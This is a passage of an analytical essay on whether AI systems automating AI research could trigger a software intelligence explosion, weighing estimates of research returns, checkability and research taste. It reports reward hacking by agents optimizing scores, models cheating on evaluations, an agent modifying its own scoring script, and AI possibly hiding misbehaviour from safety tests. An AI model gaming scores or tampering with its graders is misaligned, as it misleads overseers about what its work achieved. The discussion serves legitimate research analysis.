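Training runs also cause delay. If each new generation of AI researchers takes months to train, the loop can't speed up beyond that unless the runs get shorter. Developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten them. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, the total time stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75%, the limit is eight months. Improvement would be slower, though, because efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to train a larger model.

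Even if r is below 1, AI progress could be very fast for a limited period. Eth and Davidson consider an extreme case in which r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year then brings 30 doublings, or about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, which they estimated at six doublings a year from software and hardware combined. By the formula, the first 12 doublings, equal to two years of progress at that rate, would take about two months. They class this as a fizzle because progress keeps slowing. Aschenbrenner similarly argues in Situational Awareness that a sudden millionfold increase in research effort could bring a huge one-off gain even if the loop could not sustain itself.

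### Estimates of r

An estimate of r compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For language models, Eth and Davidson report that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure understates software progress because it leaves out later improvements such as better prompts and extra training, while the second overstates it because it also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They therefore choose a figure between the two and conclude that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months. This is good support for premise 1, although people achieved these gains while their supply of compute was growing.

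Aschenbrenner makes a rough version of the comparison. Algorithms improve about a hundredfold in four years, while the quality-adjusted research effort at a leading lab has grown perhaps tenfold over a period of that length, which corresponds to an r of about 2. Eth and Davidson use more careful estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
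| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a type of planning problem) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition is the most relevant to today's AI, and it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. The chess, logic and planning programs mostly do not use neural networks. The crudest estimate, for algorithms in general, divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

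Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these numbers leave out. Improvements made after training might double r because they multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities might double it again. This brings their estimate to between about 1 and 4. But an explosion on fixed hardware would lack the growing supply of compute that past researchers had, so they lower the range to between about 0.5 and 2. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, with some reluctance because they don't want readers to fixate on the exact number.

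That probability is conditional on systems that can do all AI research already existing, and on nobody deliberately slowing them down. It is therefore mostly a judgement about premise 5 and doesn't estimate whether a narrow system could do all AI research. The argument also depends on generality in a less obvious way. Every estimate of r in the table is based on human researchers, who could borrow ideas from physics, biology or economics when their own field ran out of them. A specialized AI system might run out of ideas sooner, which would make its r lower.

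The measurements also have problems. Epoch estimated research effort by counting people who published papers, but the average author may have become better or worse over the decade. The image recognition estimate measures training efficiency, while the number of copies a company can run depends on running efficiency. The two have sometimes improved at similar rates. In an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

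More recent work has shifted the evidence slightly towards an explosion. GovAI's paper cites an analysis by Ho and Whitfill that finds central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper calls the uncertainty substantial, and these are again historical figures from a period of growing compute, so they make premise 5 more plausible but don't establish it.

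### One number for every ability

The formula uses one symbol, S, for the level of software, but S means different things at different points in the argument. In the historical data, it is how efficiently programs recognize images or solve puzzles. In the feedback loop, it is how fast AI systems get research done. In the conclusion, which is about AI that far surpasses people, it is a measure of general ability.

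Once AI does all the research, Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled if a change helps further research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. By this definition, S measures only research ability, so a system could become a thousand times better on this scale without getting any better at diagnosing illness.

In Chalmers' argument, S corresponds to G, the capacity that amplifies itself, and ability at all other work corresponds to H. Suppose that H, on some suitable scale, grows in proportion to S^e. If e is 1, ability at other work doubles each time research ability doubles, and if e is zero, it never improves. The loop runs at the same speed whatever the value of e, because it doesn't depend on H. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, research ability would rise a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, in 4.4 months. Over the same period, ability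 at other work would also rise a thousandfold if e were 1, but would only double if e were 0.1.

Premise 6 means that e is well above zero. This is a reasonable guess for general models, since a cheaper way to train or run a language model helps with every subject the model covers. For an AI specialized in AI research, an estimate of r is not evidence for or against the premise. GovAI's paper gives one reason e might differ between fields: AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, while advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

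Even within research, a single number may not be enough to describe research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. In one of his examples, the model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system would do better than a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

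He therefore splits the software level in two. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Each has its own returns, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. This is because copies that need less compute don't help with tasks that no copy can do, and being able to do more tasks is of limited use if there are too few copies to do them.

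Tadepalli takes his figures for growth in efficiency from earlier studies. For capability, he uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. That length has doubled every four to seven months. His central estimates are 3.45 for the returns in capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the returns in efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

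An r of 1.07 is barely high enough for an explosion. By the formula above, each doubling would take 96% as long as the last, and ten doublings would take 8.2 months instead of the 10 months they would take under steady exponential growth. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so these figures are little help in judging whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the loop.

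His results weaken any confident version of premise 5. Both of his measures concern research alone, so his model is no more informative about law or medicine than Eth and Davidson's. But separating the two measures shows what would happen if some part of AI research needed broad knowledge that a specialized system could never acquire. The system's capability would stop rising at that point, and people would set the pace on the remaining tasks, however cheap its copies became.

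## Is AI research an unusually bounded and checkable kind of work?

An AI system specialized in AI research would have to learn much of the work through practice, and reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt. The case for such a system therefore depends on the claim that AI research has clear limits and that far more of it can be checked than in most other kinds of work.

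AI research happens on computers, so an AI agent can change a line of training code, start a small run and get the result the same afternoon. The result is often a number, such as a model's prediction error or the time a run took, so it is usually easy to tell which version did better.

The code is also a full record of the task. Anyone who has the code and data of a machine-learning experiment can run it, whereas a written protocol for a chemistry experiment leaves out much of what a practised chemist does by hand. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a paper's findings from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

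AI research is not unique in being checkable. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) lists mathematics, computer science and the optimization of computer systems as areas where a program can usually score the results. It excludes tasks that need experiments by hand. AI research overlaps heavily with these areas, but how much of it falls inside them depends on what AI researchers do.

### What the job contains

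For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. Planning and forming hypotheses seemed to take them little time, although most stressed that this work was important. Coding and debugging took far longer and remained a core part of the job even for senior people.

Owen also showed them some test tasks for AI systems, such as putting a more efficient component into an existing model, training it a little further and measuring the result, or finding a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that a system able to do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial part of their working hours. One put the share at 60%. Another thought that the first task would save only hours or days in a project lasting many months. Eight people are a small sample, and hours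 are a poor guide to what limits progress, because an afternoon of planning can determine whether the next month of coding is useful.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, gives a much finer list. It covers over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, in six categories that a summary by Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the service for users stable. The three Epoch researchers who made the list rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement, though they call the ratings quite subjective.

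Epoch's list of sixty tasks doesn't by itself show that AI research is bounded, because the number depends on how finely the researchers divided the work. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and they made finer divisions in work that involves research taste. They also expect to have missed some tasks. Some listed tasks might disappear, since AI systems may not need to write memos for each other, and future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

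The limits look less firm in Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates the work of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from that of research scientists, such as choosing between ideas and interpreting unexpected results. It then arranges the work as a ladder of four rungs:

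1. software and hardware engineering
2. conducting experiments
3. ideation, such as proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. strategy and leadership

Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for the two lower rungs but none for the upper two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that existing benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering. Realistic tests of the upper rungs would probably need a company's codebases, datasets and records of past experiments, which outsiders can't get.

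Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which each time AI takes over some kinds of work, people find that further progress requires new kinds. If research develops this way, a system that had mastered all of today's tasks would keep encountering new ones. So AI research is bounded in the sense that it happens almost entirely on computers, but the evidence that it consists of a limited set of tasks is much weaker.

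### One project, from idea to release

One project shows how checkable the work is at each step. Language models use a component called attention to draw on earlier tokens when they predict the next one. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, so sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. One of Owen's interviewees spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention.

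Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version would make its next model cheaper to train. The ratings in the last column are judgements, and other projects would differ in the details.

| Step | What success would mean | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Choose this idea over others | It was the best use of people and chips | Never cleanly, because nobody tries all the alternatives |
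| Write the code | It runs and gives the same output as a slow, trusted version | Within hours |
| Train a small model | The same prediction error at lower cost | Within hours |
| Explain a poor result | The true cause, whether a bad idea or a bug | Within hours if a fix removes the problem, otherwise never cleanly |
| Train the large model | The saving survives | Only at full scale |
| Keep the large run healthy | The run recovers from faults and ends where it should | Within hours for crashes, only at full scale for slow damage |
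| Decide whether to release the model | It is useful and does no serious harm | Never cleanly |

The fourth step is harder than it might seem, because a computer can easily confirm that a program ran, but the program can still test the wrong thing. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. That could mean that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. Another said that the hardest bugs produce no error message, only mathematically wrong results.

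Some of the work on large runs is checkable too. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude, the company's model, to investigate. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. But a crash is an unusually clear signal. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring large runs can involve rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, and that there is little data on how well AI does this. Unless someone writes down all of these interventions, the code is not a full record of the work.

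### What AI has achieved when it had a score

AlphaEvolve searches for programs using a scorer written by a human, so it works only on the checkable part of the work. A language model proposes changes to the programs after receiving earlier programs and their scores. To save compute, a user can set up tests of increasing difficulty, so that only candidates that do well on the tests needing little compute go on to those needing more. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

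Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up a central operation in the Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so this is a small feedback loop. This kind of optimization took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

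Speeding up the operation by 23% cut training time by only 1% because the operation took up only about a twentieth of that time. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. AlphaEvolve might find many of them, but each would need a part of the system that could still be improved. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The company chose these examples itself and does not say how often the search failed.

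Anthropic's figures are more dramatic. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

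This is strong evidence that AI can beat people at improving a program when someone else has set the goal and the measure. It doesn't show that AI could make training a leading model 52 times cheaper. How much a program can be sped up depends on how inefficient it was to begin with, and code that a large company runs every day is probably much more efficient than the starting code in a short exercise. Google's 1% may be a better guide to the size of a single improvement in a system that experts have already tuned.

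In another project, Claude agents also had to come up with the ideas. Anthropic asked them how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

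The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other, so the result reaches the lower part of the third rung on Toner and colleagues' ladder. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which turned an open question into a search for a higher score.

Srikanth and colleagues used the same approach on the research agent itself. Over eight days, a human-engineered agent proposed 99 rewrites of a simpler one. Each version had to improve code for machine learning, difficult planning puzzles and other AI agents on a fixed budget, so a rewrite could not win just by spending more. Seven rewrites each beat the best previous version, raising the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749.

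Scores were expected to rise on the tasks used to select the winners, so the more important test used four outside benchmarks. The final version matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection. Better ways of searching for a high score can therefore carry over to a new subject, at least when results in that subject can also be scored.

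These results support the claim that much of AI research is checkable, though general language models did the work in every case.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The main objection is that a score is only a stand-in for what the researcher wants. A system that searches hard for a high score will find real improvements, but it will also find ways to raise the score without them, which is called reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happened when they asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. They timed each program on its own, then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the original agent had hacked the reward in 55% of cases.

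Ordinary programming has a similar problem. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts a patch as correct if the project's tests pass. The best models' scores rose from a few percent to near the maximum in two years. But METR found that maintainers of such projects would reject many of the AI-written patches that pass. Tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought of, while maintainers also need code that other programmers can understand and build on.

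Cheating can also make progress harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, and its estimates varied widely depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Forecasts that extend the trend in these estimates are uncertain for the same reason.

In AI research, the most serious gap is often the one between small and large models. Anthropic says that the agents' results on supervision did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The opposite also happens. One of Owen's interviewees said that work on the newest models includes finding training methods that work on large models but never worked on small ones. A search through thousands of small experiments could miss these methods every time, because tests on small models would reject them.

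Some of the trouble is plain noise. Suppose that the real effects of a large set of proposed changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, and that the error in each measurement also has a standard deviation of 1%. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a change's real effect is

measured effect × (variance of real effects ÷ (variance of real effects + variance of errors)).

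Here the fraction is one half, so a change that measures 3% better is probably only about 1.5% better. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the fraction to 0.8. An average of 3% would then suggest a real gain of 2.4%. With enough compute, more tests on small models can remove this kind of error, but they can't show whether a method behaves differently in a large model.

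The objection also affects how much anyone can conclude from the successes so far. Toner and colleagues report a view that the tasks AI is now taking over are systematically easier to describe and assess than the rest. On that view, fast progress on these tasks only brings AI sooner to the ones where it gets stuck. Epoch AI warns of the same risk in forecasting, where people tend to extend whichever trend is easiest to measure. It contrasts adapting a small language model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

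### Can better scorers solve the problem?

People can replace a bad scorer with a better one and test that too, and so, increasingly, can AI systems. This is why Srikanth and colleagues required the rewrites they tested to win on hidden data. Reward hacking played no part in the selection, yet its rate on the graphics-chip programs fell from 55% to 32% (from about 21 to about 12 of 38 cases), below the human-engineered agent's 39%. The sample is small, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible, but heavy selection on a well-guarded score did not make the cheating worse here.

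In the same run, the final agent had acquired a small patch that stopped one task's scoring script from breaking down completely whenever a single test case failed. The patch was helpful, but it also shows that the agent could affect the process that graded it, and an unwelcome change might have been just as easy to make.

AI systems already produce many scorers. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Developers also use language models on a massive scale to judge other models' output, for example when filtering training data. These judges can score work that no simple program can grade, but they can also be wrong.

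Anthropic tested an automated code reviewer on past changes to its code whose outcomes were already known. If the reviewer had examined every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. This is useful because human engineers had let these bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

A company could test its small experiments in the same way. It would take ideas it had already tried in large models, test them again in small ones, and check whether the small-model scores ranked them in the same order as the large-model results. If they did, thousands of small tests could replace a few large ones. But each data point for this comparison requires a full-scale result, and small tests that rank past ideas correctly may fail for a method unlike any of them.

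Good scorers are much harder to write for some problems than for others. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who put in significant effort over many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Many of the details only became clear once they had seen some results. If this is common even in mathematics, it is probably common in AI research too, and a specialized AI system that depended on people for its scorers would often have to wait for them.

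Safety research may be even harder to score. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems might hide their misbehaviour, which would make it difficult to tell whether a new method had made them safer or only better at hiding it. Training cost is among the easiest things to score, because researchers can eventually measure what a large run cost and how well the model predicts. Better scorers should therefore help a specialist most with making known kinds of model cheaper, and least with work where nobody can observe the right answer even afterwards.

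Research can also be scored as a whole, by comparing how much progress two researchers bring about. Srikanth and colleagues tried this with what they call an ignition test. They had an improved agent from the middle of their run propose rewrites, and compared it with the human-engineered agent that had previously done so. Each led three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The improved agent seemed to get there in fewer steps, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Whether the feedback loop accelerates depends on whether each generation is better at improving the next, and a decisive comparison was too expensive even with small agents and well-defined tasks.

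## Does research depend on general judgement and knowledge?

Researchers can use a score to compare existing ideas on a chosen measure, but they need research taste to decide what to try and what to measure. If AI research turns out to be too broad for a specialized AI system, taste is the most likely reason, because it is the part of the job where general knowledge and judgement seem to matter most.

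Knowledge of other fields, such as physics or medicine, is different from general judgement, which is the ability to reason well about an unfamiliar matter that nobody can score. Research taste might need both or neither. Chess players develop an intuition for which moves deserve attention by playing thousands of games. If research taste develops the same way, a specialist could acquire it through long experience of a single field.

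### The parts of research taste

Taste covers at least four skills: choosing the question, predicting which experiment will pay off, reading an unexpected result, and knowing when to stop.

Deciding which research question is worth answering takes broad knowledge. An AI company might want to make training cheaper, stop its model from inventing legal citations, or find out whether the model behaves differently during tests. Comparing these aims requires some idea of what lawyers do with citations, what customers will pay for and which risks are serious. Once somebody has fixed the goal, the research requires much less broad knowledge. A specialist that only has to lower the cost of training must still decide whether the data or the network design currently wastes more compute, but knowledge of machine learning is enough for that.

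Predicting which experiment will succeed is closer to a craft, and it doesn't obviously require knowledge of fields like law or medicine. A researcher might have a dozen possible changes to a model and only enough chips to test two. Other people have usually tried something similar, and small tests give results within hours, so researchers gain experience quickly.

Explaining an unexpected result sometimes takes knowledge from outside AI research and sometimes only experience of the field. Suppose a new model scores five points lower than the old one on a set of medical questions. The cause could be a bug in the scoring script or a bad batch of training data, and anyone who has seen many failed runs would check for both. But perhaps doctors changed their treatment guidelines last year, and the new model gives the current advice but the answer key is out of date. A researcher who knows no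 medicine could look this up, but would first have to suspect the key. When the surprise is about training cost, the cause is more likely to be in the code, data or numbers, where experience of the field is enough.

Knowing when to stop is partly arithmetic. Suppose a team thinks that a new idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound idea would show a clear gain in any given week with probability one third. Success would be worth $100,000 and each week costs $10,000. The first week has a one in six chance of success, which is worth about $16,700, so the team should start. After n weeks without a gain, the chance that the idea is sound has fallen to

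(2/3)ⁿ ÷ (1 + (2/3)ⁿ).

After two weeks this is 31%, and another week is worth about $10,300, slightly more than it costs. After three weeks it is 23%, and another week is worth only $7,600, so the team should stop.

The difficult part is finding the right numbers. A researcher can learn the 50% and the one third from past projects in the same field. The $100,000 depends on what a success would be good for, so estimating it is the same problem as choosing the question.

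Experience can also mislead researchers. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small networks that memorized a table of arithmetic examples early in training but kept failing on new ones. After roughly a thousand times as many steps as memorizing took, the networks learned the general rule. Most researchers would have ended the runs long before then, because a network that has memorized its examples usually stops improving on new ones. A wide education would not have helped them avoid this mistake.

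General judgement and knowledge seem to matter most when a project concerns what a model is for, and least when it aims to make a known kind of model cheaper.

### Where AI systems fall short

Some of the most direct evidence on the taste of AI systems comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added tasks that call for judgement to its test suite, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored these and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

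Designing an evaluation is a good test of the ability to choose research questions, because the designer has to work out what METR doesn't yet know and what kind of result would be informative. It is also part of AI research, and is in the upper half of Toner and colleagues' ladder, for which they knew of no benchmarks in 2025.

Philosophy is much further from a specialist's job, but the result helps show what the models are missing. Today's leading models have processed far more philosophy than any person could read, so a lack of knowledge can hardly explain why they did badly. The same is true of evaluation design, since the models know a great deal about AI and most other subjects. Broad knowledge is therefore not sufficient for this kind of judgement, though testing general models cannot show whether it is necessary.

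The models are improving at these tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Reaching the bar doesn't make an evaluation good enough for METR to use. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentions two limits of the update. It has few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

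Progress is easier to track on tasks whose results can be checked. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two case studies. AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. People had already chosen the questions, so the agents must have fallen short in deciding what to try, interpreting the results or recognizing a good enough answer. Two cases are too few to show which. The researchers may also have been hard to please because they had already answered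 the questions themselves.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers "No", on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Companies also see a gap in their everyday work. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the models could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Poor judgement may explain the gap, but so may the vague instructions and large, unfamiliar codebases that come with real tasks.

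All of these results fit two explanations. AI systems may lack some general faculty of judgement, in which case a specialist would have even less of it. Or they may have had too little practice, because developers can't easily train a model on tasks that nobody can score. If the second explanation is right, a specialist could have excellent research taste, provided its developers found a way to give it that practice.

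It is hard to tell these accounts apart by looking at which tasks models fail. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and "don't require that much novel ideation". But tasks with one of these properties tend to have the other, and developers have probably trained most on tasks with both. METR had the same difficulty explaining why agents do better on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, than on METR's own suite. It suggested that MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications, that companies already train on similar tasks, or both. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for task properties that would explain the pattern and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, which its author attributes mostly to the limits of the data and the method.

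AI has been useful in research despite its weak taste. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, AI can greatly speed up research while people still supply most of the judgement.

### Learning taste from results

If taste comes from practice, training a model on the outcomes of past experiments should improve its taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested this for the second of the four skills. They built a system to predict which of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety rules, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined an agent that looks up papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, for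 this task.

On ideas about language processing, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for 25 human experts. Its accuracy was 77% on the full test set, which also covered other areas, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI agent had generated.

Beating experts at this test does not show that an AI system has better taste than a good researcher in her own laboratory. The experts scored 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. It is hard to believe that they have no taste at all, so the test probably leaves out much of what they normally rely on. A working researcher chooses among ideas in an area she knows well, and can run a quick trial or ask a colleague before she commits herself.

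OpenAI's o3, a leading general model at the time, did no better than random guessing, even when it could look up the same papers. It had broad knowledge and strong general reasoning but had not trained on the outcomes of such comparisons. Wen and colleagues' system had trained on them and did far better. This is good evidence that practice within a field can supply a part of taste that general ability doesn't.

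The fine-tuning may have worked only because of what GPT-4.1 had already learned from pretraining on text about a wide range of subjects, so the result does not show that general ability was unnecessary. To test this, someone could pretrain a second model only on mathematics, code and computer science, then fine-tune it in the same way. If it predicted equally well, this part of taste would not require broad knowledge.

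Later work points in the same direction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built a large set of comparisons from results on Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, models that need relatively little compute predicted at least as well as leading general models. The study covers only language processing, and its authors had not yet done enough experiments to measure how much such a predictor helps in a real search for ideas.

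The pattern also appears in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that general models predicted experimental results better than experts, and that a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still. o3 lacked the general models' initial advantage when predicting results in AI research, so the value of breadth may depend on the kind of prediction.

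Even an accuracy of 63.6% helps a lot when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose that the real values of ideas and the predictor's ratings follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The predictor then ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so we can calculate ρ from its accuracy. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the one the predictor rates highest is on average 2.51 × ρ standard deviations better. The last column of the table shows how many random ideas a researcher without a predictor would have to test to find one as good as the predictor's top-rated idea.

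| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation (ρ) | Average value of the favourite among 100 ideas | Random ideas to test for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 63.6% | 0.41 | 1.04 standard deviations | 4 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.88 standard deviations | About 20 |

Even the weaker predictor would therefore make one experiment worth about four chosen at random. The forecasting model from AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, similarly treats taste as a multiplier on the progress from a given number of experiments. The practical gain would be smaller than the table suggests, since no competent researcher picks ideas at random. The table also assumes that the predictor judges unusual ideas as well as ordinary ones, but a predictor that has learned from past results might give low ratings to ideas that have no precedent.

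Other parts of taste provide much less data to learn from. It takes about 150 comparisons to tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing (one-sided test at the 5% level, 80% chance of detecting the difference). A large company could run 150 small experiments in a day or so. But it trains its largest models perhaps a few times a year, and changes its main research direction about as rarely, so it would take decades to make 150 of those decisions. Human research leaders have the same problem, so they must either rely on general judgement for such decisions or be worse at them than they think.

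### Did diffusion models need physics?

A specialist with excellent research taste might still miss ideas from outside its field. People who believe breakthroughs need outside knowledge can point to diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, because the idea came from thermodynamics.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The developer takes a photograph and mixes in random noise according to the formula

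noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. When a is close to 1 the photograph is almost intact, and when a is close to 0 only noise is left. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and has to guess the noise. Its error is the average squared difference between its guess and the real noise, and training reduces this error over many photographs and noise levels. To make a new picture, the developer starts with pure noise and has the network remove a little at a time.

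Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Nonequilibrium thermodynamics is the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. The researchers drew on a mathematical result from this field that if the noise is added in small enough steps, each backward step has the same simple form as a forward step. A network can therefore learn to reverse the process one easy step at a time.

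But machine-learning researchers had already come close by another route. In 2008, Pascal Vincent and colleagues trained networks to clean up corrupted inputs so that they would learn useful features. In 2011, Vincent showed that learning to remove noise amounts to learning which small changes would make an image more probable. In 2013, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues generated new samples by repeatedly adding noise and removing it. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon built on Vincent's result and trained one network to remove noise at many levels, which gave them a good image generator. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues produced high-quality images with a diffusion model and showed that its training was essentially equivalent to Song and Ermon's.

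So researchers first reached the method through thermodynamics, but they could probably have reached it another way. Physics also wasn't enough to make the method work well. Ho and colleagues' images came five years after the original paper, and much of what changed in between was ordinary machine learning: a better network, a simpler training objective and more compute.

The other route also drew on physics. Song and Ermon generated images using Langevin dynamics, a method whose mathematics comes from the study of particles jiggling in a fluid. Statisticians had adopted it long before, and by 2019 it was a familiar tool in machine learning. A specialist trained only on the machine-learning literature would have known about it without knowing any other physics. Ideas from outside a field may be essential to it without each researcher having to look outside the field for them.

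An AI specialized in AI research would start with everything that machine learning had already borrowed from physics, neuroscience and statistics, which would help it for a while. But it couldn't easily borrow more, and nobody knows how many useful ideas remain in those and other fields. If there are a lot, the specialist's returns to research would be lower than a general researcher's. Speed might make up for some of this, since a system that can run thousands of experiments may rediscover by trial what a physicist would have recognized at once.

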